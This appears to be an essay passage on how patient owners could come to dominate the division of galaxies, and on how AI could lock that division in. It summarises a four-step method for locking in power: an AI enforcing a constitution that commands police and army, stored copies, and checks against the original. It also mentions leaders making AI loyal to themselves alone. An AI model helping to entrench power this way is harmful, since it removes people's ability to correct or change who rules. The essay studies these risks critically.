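People must decide who owns a galaxy before anyone can sell it, and they may decide long before patience has had much effect on who is rich. The outcome therefore depends on whether patient owners outgrow everyone else before people permanently divide up the reachable resources.

### Patience against the deadline

Suppose governments divide the galaxies in proportion to wealth 30 years after full automation, and nobody can change the division afterwards. If two owners discount at 1% and 3%, both with a curvature of 1, the more patient one will have gained on the other by a factor of only 1.8. Differences in curvature shift wealth much faster when returns are high. At a 30% return, owner B from the earlier examples, who is less patient than owner A but slower to satisfy, gains on A by a factor of about 180 in 30 years. The table shows the share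 of the galaxies each gaining owner would get if they started with 1% of the wealth.

| Years before the allotment | Patient owner with a two-point advantage | Owner B competing with A at a 30% return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 5% |
| 30 | 1.8% | 65% |
| 100 | 7% | nearly 100% |
| 230 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 500 | over 99% | nearly 100% |

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that people could start settling space surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up research. He estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. Humanity now uses about as much energy in a year as the Sun gives off in two millionths of a second. For a year's use to match one hour of the Sun's output, it would have to grow by 30% a year for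 about 82 years, or double every year for 31. Even in 82 years, a group whose patience made its wealth grow two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's would go from 1% of the total to only about 5%. Governments could also divide space by treaty before anyone was able to launch.

With so little time, the people who have a say will mostly be those already rich or powerful when full automation arrives. If settlers keep whatever they reach first, the groups that are strongest during early settlement will keep their power. If governments auction the galaxies, the richest will get most of them. Officials could instead follow some principle of fairness, but MacAskill points out that the principle might be mistaken.

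An auction would exclude many people altogether. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, so they have nothing to grow, however patient they are. They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.75 for American wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, which automation should make more valuable. If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, income inequality would stay at a high level, perhaps 0.95. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

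The number of parties with a say could also be very small. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest, because even a small lead grows quickly when AI is improving at an accelerating rate. *How to make the future better* draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who warn that leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves alone.

Very patient people who do get a seat needn't wait for their savings to grow. They can buy distant galaxies from people who care little about them, which may take only a few years. An early deadline therefore does the most harm to patient people who have nothing to trade.

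### How AI could make a division permanent

Lock-in means that people can no longer change the values steering the future, or can barely change them. The idea once had little research behind it. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, called his own discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". He had only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel to support it. Riedel later wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, which MacAskill considers the best treatment of the subject.

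Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the future locked in once its long-run form, previously unpredictable, becomes largely predictable. A society can therefore keep changing after lock-in, but only within a much narrower range. Their definition also covers rulers who could change course but never will.

Nothing has lasted like this so far, but MacAskill doesn't think that is strong evidence against lock-in, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. People lost control of the future because they died and couldn't make their successors or institutions keep to their aims, but AI could remove those limits.

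Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's method, as Forethought summarises it, has four steps. A dominant government that wanted to preserve a constitution, or a division of the galaxies, would:

1. Train an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AI power over the police and army, or make sure that all their robots obey the constitution and stop anyone from building ones that don't.
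3. Store copies of the AI in many places.
4. Restart an original copy now and then to check that later versions, which learn as they work, still have the same aims.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

Storing several copies makes an archive much more likely to survive. Suppose an archive holds five, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction every year, and robots replace any lost copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all five in the same year is one in 10 billion, so the archive has a 99.99% chance of lasting a million years. A single fortune with a 1% yearly risk of destruction would probably not last two centuries. Checking the copies against the original also stops small changes from adding up over many generations, as they did when the space colonists in an earlier example lost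 their founders' aims.

Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Each would need to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which would require researchers to understand how such systems work internally much better than they do now.

Rulers might also stop dying. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but within a few years of her death her successor, Elizabeth I, had outlawed the Mass. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and staffing the government, police and army with copies of himself. A ruler who preferred successors could design them to share the ruler's values. Such a regime might need little surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely support it. People could also alter their own minds, so a believer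 might choose to become permanently certain of a creed.

These methods can lock in owners' values while leaving their holdings free to change. If every family or movement kept its aims and discount rate forever but could still trade and invest, patient owners would keep gaining wealth relative to the others. This kind of lock-in would help them, because one of the main obstacles to Ramsey's conjecture is that heirs differ from founders. Their takeover would stop only if holdings were also fixed.

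If attacking a star system takes far more resources than defending it, whoever owns it first can keep it indefinitely. Castles and trenches once gave defenders a similar advantage, but only until someone invented a better way to attack. MacAskill suggests that defenders could keep the advantage permanently if they still had it when there was nothing important left to invent. Owners might still sell or give away some systems, but the final division would depend heavily on the first one.

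### Would it last?

Leaders who are secure for only ten years can use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, and that chance halves in each later stage even though each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. If the risk instead stays at 10% per stage, the chance of survival falls to 35% after 10,000 years and 12% after 10 million. If the regime faces a constant risk of one in a million every year, it has only an 8% chance of surviving the 2.5 million years that a ship needs to reach Andromeda.

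MacAskill expects the risk to fall because advanced technology would let people predict and manage almost any disease, flood or drought. New inventions would eventually stop upsetting the existing order, and a dominant power would have no rivals to fear. This argument is stronger for familiar shocks than for unfamiliar ones. Forethought's essay on nightwatchmen discusses vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy every particle in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether it can be triggered, but no defence around a star system would stop it. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing such a disaster, the expected number would be about 20.

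Errors in the original aims, by contrast, might not make the regime any less stable. If training gave the AI slightly wrong aims, the stored copies would have them too, and the checks in step four would protect the error. Competition and experience can set back an owner who has false beliefs about how the world works, but not one who is wrong about what is good. Forethought accepts that putting a nightwatchman on every ship would itself be a lock-in event. A code could end moral progress if it were too broad and too hard to update, but dangerous people would get round it if it were too narrow or too easy to update.

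Those in power could also decide to change course. A dictator might reflect and give up power, and a constitution can include a procedure for amending it. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could accept new rules if everyone voted for them. But MacAskill thinks that dictators are less likely to reflect because nobody can make them answer criticism, and that people who seize power are more likely than most to be sadistic or narcissistic.

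He estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, which leaves most of it unresolved. The case for lock-in is also stronger for a single secure ruler than for a division among thousands of owners, because a ruler has to preserve one set of aims, while a division lasts only if every owner can keep what they hold.

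### When selection ends by itself

Patience can also lead to a fixed division of wealth without any enforcement, because the wealth of equally patient owners with the same curvature grows at the same rate. Suppose three patient groups start with 3%, 2% and 1% of all wealth, and 94 impatient groups start with 1% each. The patient groups discount at 1%, the impatient groups discount at 3%, and all have a curvature of 1.

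| Time | Patient group 1 | Patient group 2 | Patient group 3 | All 94 impatient groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3% | 2% | 1% | 94% |
| 30 years | 5% | 3% | 2% | 90% |
| 230 years | 43% | 29% | 14% | 14% |
| Long run | 50% | 33% | 17% | practically nothing |

If an agreement fixed everyone's shares after 30 years, all 97 groups would keep roughly what they started with, whereas only three would have a lasting share if nobody interfered. Early lock-in could therefore preserve more variety than free competition, but only if all the groups took part in the agreement, since lock-in under a dictator might preserve only one group's values.

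The three patient groups keep their proportions only if their discount rates are exactly equal. If one discounted at 1% and another at 1.001%, the first's share of their joint wealth could rise from 1% to half in about 460,000 years, less than a fifth of the time it takes to reach Andromeda. Exact ties are most likely at zero, because everyone who rejects discounting on principle has that rate. Even then, differences in the curvature of their utility functions could change the groups' shares while returns were positive. But once growth had ended and returns had fallen to zero, a church, a utilitarian movement and a collector of galaxies could all keep their shares, provided none of them discounted the future.

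### What the impatient could keep

A tiny share of a very large total can still be worth a lot. A billionth of the reachable galaxies is about 20 galaxies, which would be more than enough for a community that only wanted comfortable lives for its members. But once every reachable galaxy has an owner, the total can't grow, so a group whose share keeps shrinking will own fewer galaxies and may eventually have none.

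A protected minimum share could prevent this. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* suggests banning people from selling or leasing their share or pledging it as collateral, which would be one way to protect it. Similar rules already exist in the United States, where people can't sign away their Social Security benefits or most of their pension rights, and beneficiaries of a "spendthrift" trust can't sell their future payments. An AI that enforced a constitution could in principle protect minimum shares for as long as it lasted.

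The main cost, as noted earlier, is that such a rule blocks trades that both sides want. In the earlier example, the 1% of people who don't discount could buy everyone else's claims to the distant galaxies. The table shows how protecting part of each claim would change their final share:

| Protected part of each claim | Buyers' final share |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One tenth | 90.1% |
| All | 1% |

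A modest minimum therefore leaves buyers with linear values most of what they could have achieved, while a complete ban on sales takes away nearly all of it. Protecting easily satisfied values would take far fewer resources. If 10,000 groups with such values each received 1,000 galaxies, they would have only 0.05% of the total. Forethought recommends setting aside a small fraction of resources for them, partly because nobody can be sure which moral view is right.

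The rule also restricts the people it protects. Someone who would happily trade a distant galaxy for more comfort today can't, because later members of the group might want it. A ban on sales also doesn't stop people from using up what they own. To preserve a group's resources, the rule would have to limit how fast the group could use them, and an impatient community would then survive only because the law forced it to behave patiently.

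Another way to protect variety is to allot resources in stages. According to *Contra AI 2040*, the scenario it responds to proposes releasing a tenth of all resources immediately, another tenth after 100 years, another after 1,000 years and so on. The essay would instead allot everything within 1,000 light years first and leave each further shell to a later competition or civic process, so that people could correct mistakes between rounds. It also warns that people who expect to keep for ever whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives will take reckless risks beforehand and resist safety measures that might delay their reward.

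Dividing space in stages helps the less patient only if wealth doesn't decide the later rounds. If each round were an auction, and the patient owner from the first table started with 1% of the wealth, that owner could buy about 1% of the first round, 7% of the second and nearly all of the third. If every person instead received an equal claim in each round, patience wouldn't affect how much anyone was allotted, though it could still affect who bought the claims later.

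Delay raises the same problem. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends postponing decisions about space, making new global institutions explicitly temporary and trying to slow the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. Postponement gives people time to find errors and include more groups in the decisions. But if people went on saving and investing as usual during a 500-year pause, the patient owner's share would rise from 1% to over 99%. To have a long period of reflection without losing other values, people would have to redistribute wealth during the pause or agree at the start to ignore wealth when dividing the galaxies. They would also have to prevent the temporary institutions from becoming permanent.

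The expansion of the universe may eventually also provide some protection, by cutting groups of galaxies off from one another. People in one group will then no longer be able to buy, tax or conquer anything in another. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off at that point, and that most of the lives ever lived might come afterward. An impatient community that still held a whole group of galaxies would be safe from more patient outsiders, but it could lose its resources to more patient people within it.
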